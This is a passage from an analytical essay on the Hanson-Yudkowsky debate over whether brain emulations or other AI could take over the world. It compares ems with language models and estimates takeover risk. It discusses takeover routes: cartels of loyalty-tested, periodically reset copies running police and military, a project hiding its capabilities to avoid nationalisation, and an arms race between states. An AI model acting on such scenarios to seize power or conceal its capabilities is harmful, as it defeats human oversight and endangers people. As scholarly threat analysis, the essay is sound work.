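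Yudkowsky thought ems would inherit this difficulty because they belong to the family of modified humans, not AIs. He also expected them to resent being exploited, and he imagined many smart copies that seemed nice at first and then slowly went insane, all in the same way. This last problem is particular to ems, because copies of one person share that person's weaknesses.

Yudkowsky at first thought of ems as people made of silicon instead of carbon, and wrote that he was not much impressed by the difference in material. On that view, Hanson's scenario was "more of the same but faster", and not a singularity in either of the senses Yudkowsky recognised. One, from the writer Vernor Vinge, is a horizon beyond which people cannot predict events because smarter minds are causing them. The other is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Ems who think like people but run a thousand times faster would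 not necessarily produce either.

If so, Hanson was justified in applying economics to emulations. Economists study how people respond to prices, rivals and opportunities, and emulations would still be people, even if they were fast and cheap.

Yudkowsky also objects that any technology able to make ems a thousand times cheaper could upgrade them too, which undercuts this picture. Together the two points pose a dilemma for Hanson. If nobody can safely alter ems, they will stay expensive and change the world slowly. If engineers can alter them enough to cut their cost a thousandfold, they can also make them smarter, and ems will not remain "more of the same" for long.

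Hanson's scenario depends on ways to run an emulation with less computation that don't also show how to make it smarter, and at least some exist. Izhikevich's simplified neuron model, for instance, doesn't show how to make a person better at mathematics. Engineers reducing computation also have a clear target, because the simplified emulation should behave just like the original, while engineers trying to make a smarter emulation have no original to match.

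Yudkowsky's point still holds in a weaker form. Hanson's engineers could search for upgrades by the same trial and error as for shortcuts, making many tweaks and testing whether each one improved the em's performance. Most tweaks would do harm, but the engineers could discard those copies and keep the rare improvement. Carl Shulman expected ems to develop "digital nootropics", software versions of drugs that improve thinking. Even without these, a project could improve a tired em's performance by restarting it from a copy saved after a good night's sleep.

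Hanson had not ruled out upgrades. In the same post, he expected some groups to try larger reorganisations of em minds once an em economy was thriving, but his experience in AI research led him to think that these would be very hard to find. The two men therefore disagreed more about how soon and how easily an em could be turned into something else than about what an em is. Small upgrades seem likely to come early, but large ones probably require understanding how the brain thinks. Whether emulated researchers could gain that understanding at a runaway pace is a separate question.

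### Where large language models fit

The debaters of 2008 contrasted minds that programmers write with minds copied from human brains. Today's language models fit neither description. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but training, not a person, sets the model's billions of parameters. The training material comes from people, but no one scans a brain.

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the early OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that AI developers were building "ghosts" rather than animals. Evolution produced animal brains with a great deal built in, so a zebra can run a few minutes after birth. Developers train language models to imitate what people have put on the internet. Karpathy thinks this produces a different kind of intelligence, one that starts from a different point in the space of possible minds.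 In a blog post quoted in *speaking with ghosts*, he calls the models "imperfect replicas", distilled from humanity's documents.

A language model replicates documents rather than the people who wrote them. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), can store only about 0.07 bits per token. Karpathy calls what remains a "hazy recollection" of the text. A model that can't retain most of what people wrote has not captured the brains that wrote it. This is the diary problem from the definition of emulation, applied to the whole internet.

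Zanichelli and colleagues offer a more formal test, which grades brain models on seven features using a scale from pure simulation to full emulation. A typical artificial neural network has only one type of neuron and doesn't really model time, so it scores at the bottom on both features. A language model also has no wiring data from a real brain and no neuromodulators, and its connections normally stay fixed during use. In their summary of the report, Zanichelli and colleagues compare AI to cut glass that sparkles like a diamond, and emulation to a diamond grown in a laboratory.

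Language models seem best described as de novo AI with distant neuromorphic origins. They might count as neuromorphic because they are neural networks, an idea engineers took from biology. Bostrom's 2014 list of what was already known about the brain began with its being a neural network that learns by reinforcement, and developers now use both neural networks and reinforcement learning. But engineers borrowed these ideas long ago and followed the biology only loosely. Karpathy finds the similarities between language models and people surprising because "we're not trying to build a human brain directly".

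Under the heading of AI, Bostrom's book discusses an approach closer to emulation, in which programmers would search for human-level intelligence by brute force, rerunning the evolution of nervous systems on a computer. He estimated that doing this in a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 3 × 10¹⁶. He concluded that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap, though at the growth rate he gives, a century would just about reach the bottom of his range. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* thought the estimate might be far too high. Evolution keeps whichever random changes work, whereas the standard way of training a neural network calculates which direction to adjust every number in. The commenter suggested that this difference alone might reduce the computation needed by ten orders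 of magnitude.

Developers of language models also avoid evolving intelligence again, by training on what already-evolved brains have written. Karpathy calls this stage of training "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gets a model to a useful starting point. Emulation attracted Hanson in 1994 because it could reproduce the brain's abilities without anyone knowing how they work, and training on text has the same advantage. It copies the brain's output instead of its parts, which has turned out to be much cheaper.

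A language model learns from both honest and dishonest people and can imitate either, and developers then train it further towards the behaviour they want. Its goals therefore start closer to human concerns than those of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. But unlike an emulation, it isn't a copy of a particular person whose past conduct could show how it will behave when nobody is checking.

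On self-modification, too, language models fall between the cases of 2008. A model trying to improve itself could easily read its training program, but its billions of trained numbers would be about as obscure to it as an em's synapses are to the em. Unlike a brain, though, it has a training recipe, which its developers can change to train a successor. Small adjustments take little computing power or time, but a new model from scratch needs a full training run, which takes a lot of both. The AI in Yudkowsky's argument could rewrite its own source code and carry on thinking as something better, whereas a fundamentally better design for a language model would require training a new one.

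## Why did Hanson analyse emulation without other machine intelligence?

Hanson said in the comments on "Emulations Go Foom", not in the text itself, that he was leaving out every other kind of machine intelligence. He did so after his critics had raised the matter. Shulman asked when hand-coded AI would enter the scenario. He imagined emulated researchers who could study for a hundred years in eight hours of calendar time, then split into a million copies that ran a thousand times faster than people. He asked whether Hanson's experience of AI research really suggested that these researchers couldn't build a superhuman AI within a month. Yudkowsky also objected in the comments that ems were not really AI.

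Hanson replied to everyone in a single comment, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, that his scenario "assumes whole-brain emulation without other forms of machine intelligence". He said other posts would be needed to examine how likely this scenario was compared with others, and what would happen in those. His post was only meant to explore whether anyone needed to worry about friendliness in this scenario.

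This makes the post a conditional scenario, like the 1994 essay. Hanson wasn't claiming that other AI was impossible, since four days earlier he had listed hand-coding as one of at least two feasible approaches. But in the comment he set Shulman's question aside. The comment is also narrower in scope than the post's opening sentence, in which Hanson proposed to "consider the AI-foom issue" by describing emulations. If the post bears on that wider issue, he needs a reason to think we can learn about other machines from ems.

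### An older assumption, and what it does

Hanson had made much the same assumption in 1994. He headed the first part of his argument "If A.I. Is Hard", and much of the rest of the essay depends on that condition. In this scenario, computers could still beat people at many specific tasks, and people might use so many electronic aids that they became cyborgs. But computers couldn't replace the human brain in the middle, so human work stayed valuable.

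Hanson's whole economic analysis depends on the absence of other machine intelligence. He wrote that if people had loyal human-level AIs, it would be like each of them owning a hundred slaves as skilled as themselves, and there would be hardly any point in working. Without such AIs, an upload can earn a wage, so investors have a reason to pay for making one. But if an ordinary program could already do a company's accounts for a tenth of what it costs to run an uploaded accountant, the company would have no use for the upload. A project that had spent billions on scanning accountants would then lose its money.

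The 2008 post relies on the assumption for the same reason. Hanson thought exclusive rights to an em that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, which is true only if no cheaper machine has already driven down the price of the same work.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) makes a milder assumption. Other AI exists and keeps improving, but it is less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive, so employers badly want em labour for a substantial period. This assumption is a forecast based on how fast AI had progressed in the past, so later evidence can count against it. Developments in AI research cannot refute the 2008 stipulation, though they can make the stipulated world less likely.

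### His reasons

The only reason Hanson gives in the post is that emulation was the AI scenario he understood best. He was blunter in a later interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, where he said that he made simplifying assumptions wherever he needed them to get concrete results, and called this "looking for the keys under the lamppost". The phrase comes from an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street light because he can see there, though he dropped them somewhere else. Hanson's defence was that theorists usually work this way. That seems a fair reason to begin with emulation, but it isn't evidence that emulation will happen.

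In a 2008 comment, Hanson said he also left out hand-coded AIs to isolate one question. If his scenario had included both ems and hand-coded AIs, and one project had taken over the world, it would have been hard to tell which technology was responsible.

He also told Fitch he worried that writing about the future across so many fields would make him an eccentric who had lost touch with what other scholars know. He tried to guard against this by making one big assumption, already common in science fiction and futurism, and applying standard social science to it. Adding a second kind of mind would have required a second set of unusual assumptions, though he does not draw that conclusion himself.

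Hanson expected emulation to come first, which is probably another reason he left out other AI. Around the time the book came out, he told a seminar at MIT IDE, the university's research initiative on the digital economy, that emulation was "a good guess" for the source of the next transition as disruptive as farming or industry. But the link is an inference. When he made the stipulation in 2008, he did not give this reason, and he left the scenario's likelihood to other posts.

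Hanson didn't think that economics needed human agents. When Yudkowsky pressed him on this in December 2008, he said that simple economic models would work about as well for AIs. This makes it less safe to infer that he chose ems because they are people, whose behaviour economists already study.

A 2015 research proposal from George Mason University, *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, counts against Hanson's claim to understand the scenario well. In it, he wrote that the transition to an em world seemed especially jerky and hard to forecast, because almost-finished emulations have little economic value. He had therefore mostly studied what the world would be like afterwards. But in 2008 he had used emulation, the scenario he understood best, to consider whether the first successful project could take over the world, which is a question about the transition.

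### How likely does a scenario have to be?

Hanson thinks an improbable scenario can still be worth studying. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that if the future is important enough for a hundred books about different scenarios, every scenario with at least a 1% chance should have its own book. He thought the em scenario met that standard. He also wanted betting markets to estimate how likely each disruptive technology was and when it would arrive, so that someone writing a book about a scenario would not also have to work out its odds.

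By the same rule, Yudkowsky's foom scenario would narrowly fail to merit a book, because Hanson put its probability at less than 1%. Hanson still wanted somebody to work on it, so he probably didn't mean the threshold very strictly.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated how useful his analysis would be. He expected it to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% without assuming that they would. He put the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

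Given the 30% figure, a reader can accept all of Hanson's assumptions and still reject most of his conclusions. Bryan Caplan, an economist in Hanson's department at George Mason, did roughly this on Econlib (2016), where he concluded that most of the book's detail was roughly the opposite of what would really happen. Since two economists from the same department can disagree this much, assuming that ems exist doesn't settle what economics implies about them.

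### What a result about ems says about the total risk

Suppose that Hanson was right, and a world in which emulation comes first has very little chance of a takeover. How much should this reassure someone who doesn't know what will come first? The answer follows from a standard rule of probability:

P(takeover) = P(emulation first) × P(takeover | emulation first) + P(other AI first) × P(takeover | other AI first)

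The vertical bar means "given that". The formula assumes that human-level machine intelligence arrives by one of the two routes, so their chances add up to one.

Suppose a reader initially thinks the chance of a takeover is 20% whether emulation or other AI comes first, so her total is also 20%. Hanson's argument about ems fully persuades her, and she cuts the figure for emulation to 1%. She leaves the figure for other AI at 20% because he has said nothing about it. The table shows her new total under two views about which will come first. The numbers are only illustrative.

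| | 60% chance that emulation is first | 5% chance that emulation is first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk from worlds where emulation is first | 0.6 × 1% = 0.6% | 0.05 × 1% = 0.05% |
| Risk from worlds where other AI is first | 0.4 × 20% = 8% | 0.95 × 20% = 19% |
| Total chance of a takeover | 8.6% | 19.05% |

If emulation is the more likely route, Hanson's argument cuts her total by more than half. The argument is equally good if emulation has only a 5% chance of being first, but it then lowers the total by less than one percentage point. Even a proof that ems could never take over would only reduce it from 19.05% to 19%.

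This is the main drawback of the stipulation, and it grows as emulation becomes less likely to arrive first. Hanson had less reason to notice it than his critics did. He thought a sudden takeover was very unlikely by either route, so his estimate of the total risk was low and depended little on which arrived first. Yudkowsky thought nearly all the danger lay in the part of the problem Hanson had set aside.

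Hanson analysed a world with ems and no other machine intelligence, but the formula needs a figure for worlds where emulation comes *first*, including whatever happens if the ems go on to build other AI. A 1% chance of takeover by ems would cover only a month if they built it that quickly, as Shulman suggested, but a whole era if they took many generations of their own time.

### Ems as a test case

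A result about ems could matter beyond the em scenario if the reasons behind it also applied to other AI. Hanson thought they largely did, which connects his narrow scenario to the general dispute over foom.

Hanson had begun preparing the argument ten days before the post, with an imaginary company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses them to make still better tools, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had been large enough to change the world economy's growth rate by much. He then asked why anyone who would not believe UberTool should believe that a small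 team of AI minds could do the same.

Ems were a harder test than UberTool because nobody doubted that they would change the world. Hanson still expected them to arrive among close rivals. At the end of the comments, Yudkowsky remarked that "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed and replied that the vast majority of fooms may then be slow and not require friendliness, so anyone who fears a particular one needs a positive argument that it is an exception.

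This argument is about the burden of proof. It does not show that de novo AI would be slow or safe, and Hanson's "may" is fairly cautious.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was counting the wrong cases. He asked how Engelbart's team differed from the two previous occasions when something had taken over the world, and said he didn't mean farming or industry. Hanson accepted that some early winners had taken everything. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth, and humans gained a vast lead over other animals. He thought this was mainly because innovations didn't easily leak from the leaders to everyone else. A chimpanzee can't copy language by watching people talk in the way that a farmer can copy a neighbour's new plough.

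So Hanson's own account of history contains exceptions, and his explanation of them suggests that a positive argument for foom would have to show either that rivals couldn't copy a machine's improvements or that the improvements would come too quickly for copying to help. Yudkowsky thought that a mind redesigning itself might well meet the second condition. Analysing ems can't test this idea, because ems are hard to redesign.

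Another part of the result for ems is also specific to them. On 16 November, Hanson listed factors that affect whether one competitor pulls ahead of the rest, including the number of competitors, how much information leaks, and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. Hanson wasn't sure he understood that one.

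Both men could therefore apply nearly the same list to any new technology and get different answers for different technologies. Hanson expected the leading em project to be little more than a year ahead, partly because he couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. Its rivals would be working on something similar and could quickly copy whatever had succeeded. There may be many more ways to build a mind from scratch, and if the winner used a very different design, its rivals may have to start again before they can copy it. Leaks through staff, suppliers and customers seem more likely to happen with both technologies, because people will work on either one.

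How much of Hanson's analysis carries over to other AI matters more than its result about ems. The reader from the earlier example thinks emulation has only a 5% chance of being first. If Hanson's point about leaks leads her to halve her figure for other AI, from 20% to 10%, her total falls from 19.05% to 9.55%. This drop is ten times as large as the one from learning that ems were safe.

### Would the result hold for minds unlike ours?

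In December 2008 Yudkowsky tried to say what bothered him most about Hanson's approach. He said Hanson's scenarios were full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky's own argument was about what happens when somebody starts changing the brain designs inside the boxes.

Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, a post named after the rational agent of economic theory. He found the complaint odd, because people usually accuse economists of the opposite. Unless they have a reason to be more realistic, economists assume that people are identical, selfish and immortal, know everything and make no mental mistakes. To a first approximation, he wrote, "economists can't usually tell if the agents in their models are AIs or human!" He argued that no model can include everything, so critics should say which missing detail would change the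 answer.

Hanson himself suggested that AIs, besides doing everything ems could do as software, might buy and sell parts of minds, or reveal their inner workings to prove that they were honest or would keep a promise. He also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that an economy of genuinely selfish beings would fall apart or have to spend vastly more on policing. He thought that economists understood how selfish creatures cooperate, and that such creatures would need only somewhat more policing than people do.

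This is a good answer to the worry that AIs would have strange or selfish motives, because trade doesn't require the traders to like each other, but it is a much weaker answer to the worry about takeover. One of the standard assumptions Hanson lists is that every deal is perfectly enforced. A model that assumes this can't show whether courts and police could still enforce deals against a machine far more capable than they are. Hanson acknowledged that economists often drop the assumption when they have a reason to, and Yudkowsky thought he had given them one.

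A reader commenting on the post made a similar point. He sympathised with Hanson for facing the reverse of the usual complaint, but said he would need extremely strong arguments before believing humans could rely on their old property rights to survive among self-modifying AIs. He also suspected that economists would overrate their own field when commenting on matters outside it.

The dispute came back years later in a more technical form. Economists study the principal-agent problem, which arises when one person hires another whose aims differ from hers and whose work she can't fully check. They call what the agent gains from this "agency rents". According to *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Hanson argued that a scenario from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was essentially a problem of this kind and implied extremely high rents. He thought the economic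 literature was strong evidence against rents that high. Here too, the argument depends on whether models of ordinary employers and workers still hold when the worker is a machine that may be much more capable than its employer.

Economists can at least begin to check how today's AI systems behave. Language models learn partly from economics textbooks and accounts of human behaviour, and where they don't act like the agents in those textbooks, they may show the same biases as people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) advises economists to resist the temptation to simply relabel the humans in their existing models as AIs, mainly because there isn't enough evidence about how AIs behave. Recent work has challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences that people can steer, and few researchers have studied whether the models' beliefs are stable or well calibrated.

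An economist who predicts how an agent will respond to a new price has to assume that the agent's preferences haven't changed. This assumption holds about as well for ems as it does for people. Economists would have to establish it separately for a language model, and again for each new kind of AI.

### A separate study of other AI

Hanson eventually turned to one of the scenarios he had left aside. In June 2016, Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* recommended a three-year grant for him to study a future in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of ordinary software. The grant totalled $277,435, including $12,910 that the funder added in July 2017 because the university had raised its charge for releasing him from teaching. Ideally, the work would lead to another book.

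Hanson planned to treat AI as an extension of existing software. He would collect models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, and of how much engineers' productivity varies, then describe nearly human-level AI in the same terms. He expected the transition to AI to be easier to forecast than the one to ems, because software that falls short of human ability is still worth a lot of money. Finally, he would compare the results with his analysis of emulation, as George Mason University set out in the proposal.

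Open Philanthropy did not think this was necessarily the most likely way for AI to develop. It mainly worried that it might later conclude that the scenario had been "foreseeably very unlikely", for example because advanced AI turned out to be very different from other software. It judged the risk worth taking because it wanted thoughtful people to analyse many scenarios, and hoped that others would follow Hanson's model. The concern was reasonable. Nobody writes a language model's abilities line by line, so the cost of writing code may be a poor guide to the cost of AI.

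The study also assumed that nobody takes over, a limit that would remain even if its scenario came true. In the proposal, Hanson distinguished three types of AI that might reach human level first: emulations, accumulated software, and AI from a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds. He separately distinguished "unipolar" futures, in which one actor or tight coalition dominates, from "multipolar" ones with many influential actors. Of the six combinations, *The Age of Em* covers multipolar emulation, and the new project would cover multipolar software. The new project would share the assumption that nobody takes over, so neither study can supply the missing figure for how likely a takeover is if other AI comes first. Hanson had at least supported the assumption for ems in 2008, when he argued that em projects would have close rivals. Neither study covered Yudkowsky's foom, in which a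 breakthrough puts one machine in control.

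## Would the first successful emulation project take over the world?

Hanson assumed in his later work that nobody would take over the world, but in "Emulations Go Foom" he argued for this claim. His argument is a story about investors that starts before anyone has a working emulation.

### From the first investors to a new economy

Hanson thought society might well gain from attempting emulation even if the attempt cost a trillion dollars and had a 1% chance of working, which implies that success would be worth at least $100 trillion. He still expected nobody to pay for such an attempt, because investors would keep only a small part of its value to society, and people who can direct a trillion dollars hear too many crazy claims from clever people to believe this one.

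The calculation changes when an attempt costs less than a billion dollars. If exclusive rights to a cheap em would bring in $10 trillion, a 1% chance of getting them is worth $100 billion. A billion-dollar attempt is then a good bet even if copycats take 98% of the prize. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try for it, so the eventual leader would have rivals long before it succeeded.

Most of these projects fail within a decade because few investors put up with losses for that long, and the other projects learn from their failures what to avoid. Eventually one project produces an em that is clearly sane and cooperative. The news attracts enormous investment, even if this em is far too expensive to use. That investment is one reason Hanson expected the leader to be little more than a year ahead.

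The leader's main task is then to make its em cheaper. Hanson expected a few key insights to bring large savings, but most of the progress to come from thousands of small improvements and from good relations with suppliers, distributors and regulators. No team is likely to be best at all of this. The first project to build an em might not be the first to sell one, and the first seller might not be the first to make ems very cheap, which is how most of the money would be made.

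Sales begin when an em costs much less than the wages of some profession whose members are willing to be scanned. Selling ems makes it easier for secrets to leak, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. Customers and regulators would take months or years to accept ems, which gives rivals more time to catch up. Fast ems then work on improving ems and computer chips. The whole economy settles into a faster growth rate, as it did after the arrival of farming and industry.

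Hanson expected emulation to make some people so rich that Bill Gates's fortune would look trivial by comparison. He thought a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, though self-interest would discourage the powerful from wanton destruction. That might not reassure people whose countries Britain conquered, but it falls well short of one project ruling everyone.

The answer depends mainly on three premises: that technical information leaks, that progress consists mostly of many small innovations, and that there is no strong world government or powerful cartel. Hanson explicitly stated the last one as a condition. Shulman's main objection was that ems would make it false, because a group of copies would itself be a powerful cartel.

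### A cartel made of copies

Ordinary cartels tend to break up because each member can gain by cheating on the others, but copies of one em start out wanting the same things. Shulman imagined that the first project would scan some clever people who had the right expertise and a common ideology. It would then have millions of experts instead of the thousands it could hire before, all starting with the same aims. They could buy up much of the world's computing hardware, run at high speed, lobby governments and make deals. They could also use force, and one of Shulman's examples was people wearing cameras and remote-controlled bombs.

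In another version, a national government develops emulation in secret, as the United States developed the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. It scans only people it trusts, then tests their copies much harder than it could test any human recruit. It can stage temptations for a copy, inspect its digital brain, and test it until it breaks, because the original file remains intact.

Loyal people can change their minds, so the government also resets their emulations. For example, it might scan a loyal officer, run each copy for a week, then delete it and start another from the same scan. No copy serves long enough to become disillusioned. These officers run the police, the surveillance and the military robots, so the human population can no longer rebel. The risk of nuclear war still deters foreign attack, as it does today, which gives the government time to build an overwhelming lead.

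Hanson replied that projects would mainly seek profit. They would choose people who stayed sane as ems and could earn high wages, and such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also thought it would take some time to learn to change human nature much.

Shulman's plan doesn't require changing human nature, because it only restores the copies to their state on Monday. The comparison with twins also seems weak, since adult twins have led separate lives for decades and these copies have been apart for a week. The point about factions is stronger. A project trying to run a country needs generals, engineers and neuroscientists, and although the copies of one general will probably agree with each other, they may not agree with the copies of the neuroscientist. A project could avoid this by training one person's copies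 for every job, but then it would have the same blind spots everywhere.

They also disagreed about secrecy. Shulman noted that companies such as Google and the hedge fund Renaissance keep technical secrets for months or longer. The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it was better at keeping them from the Nazis. Hanson answered that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that nobody could keep a secret.

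That is true, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. Chimpanzees have had millions of years to catch up, while an em project might need to keep its secrets for only a year. Shulman's example also suggests that leaks depend on whether the staff believe in the project, and a government could select ems for that belief. Hanson's argument therefore seems much stronger for the years before the first em, when every project relies on human scientists who talk to each other and change jobs, than it does once the leader can staff its most secret work with copies of people it has tested.

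### Would governments leave it to the market?

Shulman called Hanson's assumption about profit "a big if". He argued that ems would soon outnumber people, push wages down and upset the military balance, and that a democracy would have to either deny them the vote or hand them power. He thought an American or Chinese president who understood this would very probably nationalise the company. He compared expecting states to leave emulation to private firms with expecting them to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Even if the government did nothing, the chief executive might hesitate, because the profits would be useless if the product destroyed the system of property.

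A company that expected to lose its technology in this way could try to hide it. Shulman suggested it might sell music, books and games made by fast ems through an existing company's website, without saying who made them. It might also approach a few dozen billionaires and executives anonymously and ask for time on their server farms. To prove it had ems, it could produce a complex original text moments after someone named a subject. That was a reasonable test in 2008, but any good language model can now pass it.

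Hanson thought the comparison with missiles was wrong because nuclear weapons are useful only for war, whereas companies and countries would adopt ems to save money, as they do other new technology. He accepted that the cumulative effects could be large, but said this was true of most new technology. He saw no reason why emulation would be more likely to produce a single winner than any other technology that beats competitors on cost.

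In "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller described how a race between states might start before anyone has a useful em. He imagined a group with $300 million that wants only to prove that a brain can be emulated. It rents spare computers for a thousand hours instead of buying them, which he estimated would give it access to about $3 billion of hardware. The em might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Nobody would employ it, but everyone knows that computers get cheaper, so everyone could foresee that useful ems would follow.

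Miller suspected that governments would then spend trillions on secret crash programmes. The American and Chinese militaries would each prefer that both went slowly and made sure their ems were friendly. But each would be better off racing, whatever the other did, so both would race and take huge risks. His best hope was that the United States would be so far ahead that China didn't try and the Americans felt able to take their time, but he doubted this would happen because China was growing so fast.

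A slow and expensive first em is usually considered reassuring, because the project that owns it can't do much with it. But Miller's scenario suggests that a long warning is also risky, since it gives governments years to decide that they are in a race.

In the comments, Hanson described Shulman's scenarios as "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. Miller, an economist, said he did. He wrote that if ten people are on an island with limited food, any one of them might live longest by killing the rest. He also cited the Yanomamö of Brazil as evidence that people fight when they gain from it, saying that more than a third of Yanomamö men die in warfare.

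Shulman's own claim was more careful than the island story. A selfish ruler usually has reasons to spare outsiders, because he can trade with or tax them. Those reasons disappear when an outsider's work is worth less than it costs to feed him. Shulman expected most leading powers to begin by disarming everyone else, and to kill only as much as they needed to stop others developing the same technology.

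A week after his first post, Hanson answered at length in "Total Tech Wars". He argued that any new technology produces winners and losers, so anyone can describe it as a war. If a group believes that its rivals want total victory, it will refuse to share anything with them and will not tolerate dissent at home. In his words, a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists", so careless talk about technology races could cause such a war. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on these races because they overestimate both the benefit of being first and the harm of being second.

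Hanson conceded in the same post that if one group found the last missing piece of the cell models when computers were already cheap, it could gain enormous wealth and use it however it liked. If the group also believed it was in a total war, he added, it might turn the breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage. But he said anyone who expected this needed to explain why emulation was more dangerous than other big technologies.

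Yudkowsky replied that some technologies have a single winner whatever people believe about them, and he described three possibilities. If progress is smooth enough, nobody comes to dominate even if nobody shares. If it is fairly steep, a leader who refuses to share will pull away from the rest, but sharing keeps everyone close. If it has cliffs, somebody will eventually be able to take over even if everyone has shared everything until then. Beliefs about war can be self-fulfilling only in the fairly steep case. He put nanotechnology in that category and said AI had cliffs.

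In Hanson's scenario, emulation progresses smoothly, while the plans Shulman describes would work best if progress were fairly steep. If it is steep, both men's advice makes sense. Hanson asked people not to start a war by talking about one. Shulman said that peace was possible, but that a race likely to produce a single winner had to end either in treaties backed by inspection or in trusting the leader, and he preferred treaties.

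### Evicting the Alices

Hanson and Shulman also argued about whether property could survive among ems. In Hanson's preferred version of the future, free ems rent or borrow the hardware they run on, and lose it if they can't pay. In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman imagines a Google server farm running millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, who all specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who knows the new one, offer to do the work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them, which for an em means death. They are a close-knit group, and many other ems expect to be evicted next.

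Shulman thought this created a dilemma for Hanson. If ems resist eviction, they will probably take the property of the humans and ems who own the hardware. If owners can control ems so well that millions of them accept eviction, a government can use the same control to build an obedient army and take over the world.

Hanson rejected both parts of this argument in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He argued that people with an ordinary range of personalities have accepted slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of the unproductive elderly in poor cultures that supported these practices. Few of those cultures were totalitarian. He thought owners might guarantee evicted emulations a cheap retirement in a slow virtual reality, but expected cultures that managed without such guarantees to have an advantage.

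He also listed ways to prevent revolts. Owners could fit em bodies with devices that track and disable them, or introduce new versions gradually so that the ems they replace are not all evicted at once. They could train each group of copies for several jobs, so that the group survives when one skill becomes obsolete. They could choose ems that had never rebelled, even in simulated revolts. Copies of an em could also own the hardware, so that one copy would switch off the others.

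Hanson's historical argument has a gap. The people in his examples grew up in cultures that taught them to accept an early death, while the first ems will be scans of people from rich countries who grew up expecting to live to eighty. His practical measures are more convincing, because an owner who evicts one group at a time with police support needs much less control than a government that wants to conquer its rivals.

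Testing ems in simulated revolts, however, is almost the same as the loyalty test in Shulman's secret government project. Shulman said he had already thought of such methods, and agreed that they could support many kinds of society, including Hanson's. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret and ruthless government project with a six-month lead could use them to set up a singleton. Hanson gave no number in the printed exchange. He replied that repossessing bodies and checking work histories were nowhere near enough to produce a totalitarian world government, and that Shulman needed to explain in detail how one would arise. Shulman said he had a detailed model, but explaining it would take several more posts.

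Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if computers are secure enough for owners to enforce their rights over computing time. If thieves can easily steal computing time, ems are more likely to destabilise relations between states. They lean tentatively towards projects publishing their methods, which seems to make emulation safer when computers are secure, because more groups have ems and no single one pulls ahead. If computers are insecure, however, publishing may let anyone who can break into a data centre run ems.

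Humans would depend on property even more than ems would, since humans could no longer earn a living by working. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson says humans might become like today's retired people, whom others rarely kill or rob. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this too optimistic and predicts that clever ems would find a way to take all the income from biological humans, but it doesn't explain how or why. Shulman had offered a reason in 2008, noting that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved killing and robbing an unusually prosperous minority.

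Retired people are also the parents of those who could rob them, and workers expect to retire one day. Ems might feel grateful to humans, as Hanson expects, but no em will ever become human. His better argument is probably that ems would rely on the same property laws as humans, so breaking those laws would put their own savings at risk.

### Superorganisms

In 2008 Shulman mostly described what a project might choose to do. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour copy cartels even if nobody planned them. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In a January 2010 seminar in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), he made a similar argument about any software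 that could replace human workers.

Much of the advantage comes from the ems' willingness to be deleted. A superorganism can save a worker at her most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times for work that takes less than an hour. A superorganism can also teach a subject to thousands of copies in different ways, keep the ones who learned it best, and delete the rest. Ems who cared about their own survival would refuse to take part. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one group outbid all the others for computers.

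He thought some people would already be willing to live like this. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she would die. Others might agree for the sake of a cause. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies carried on with her life.

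This willingness could make war more attractive. Shulman imagined two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. For ems who care about themselves, striking first would mean a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat the loss as ordinary deletion and replace its members as it built new hardware.

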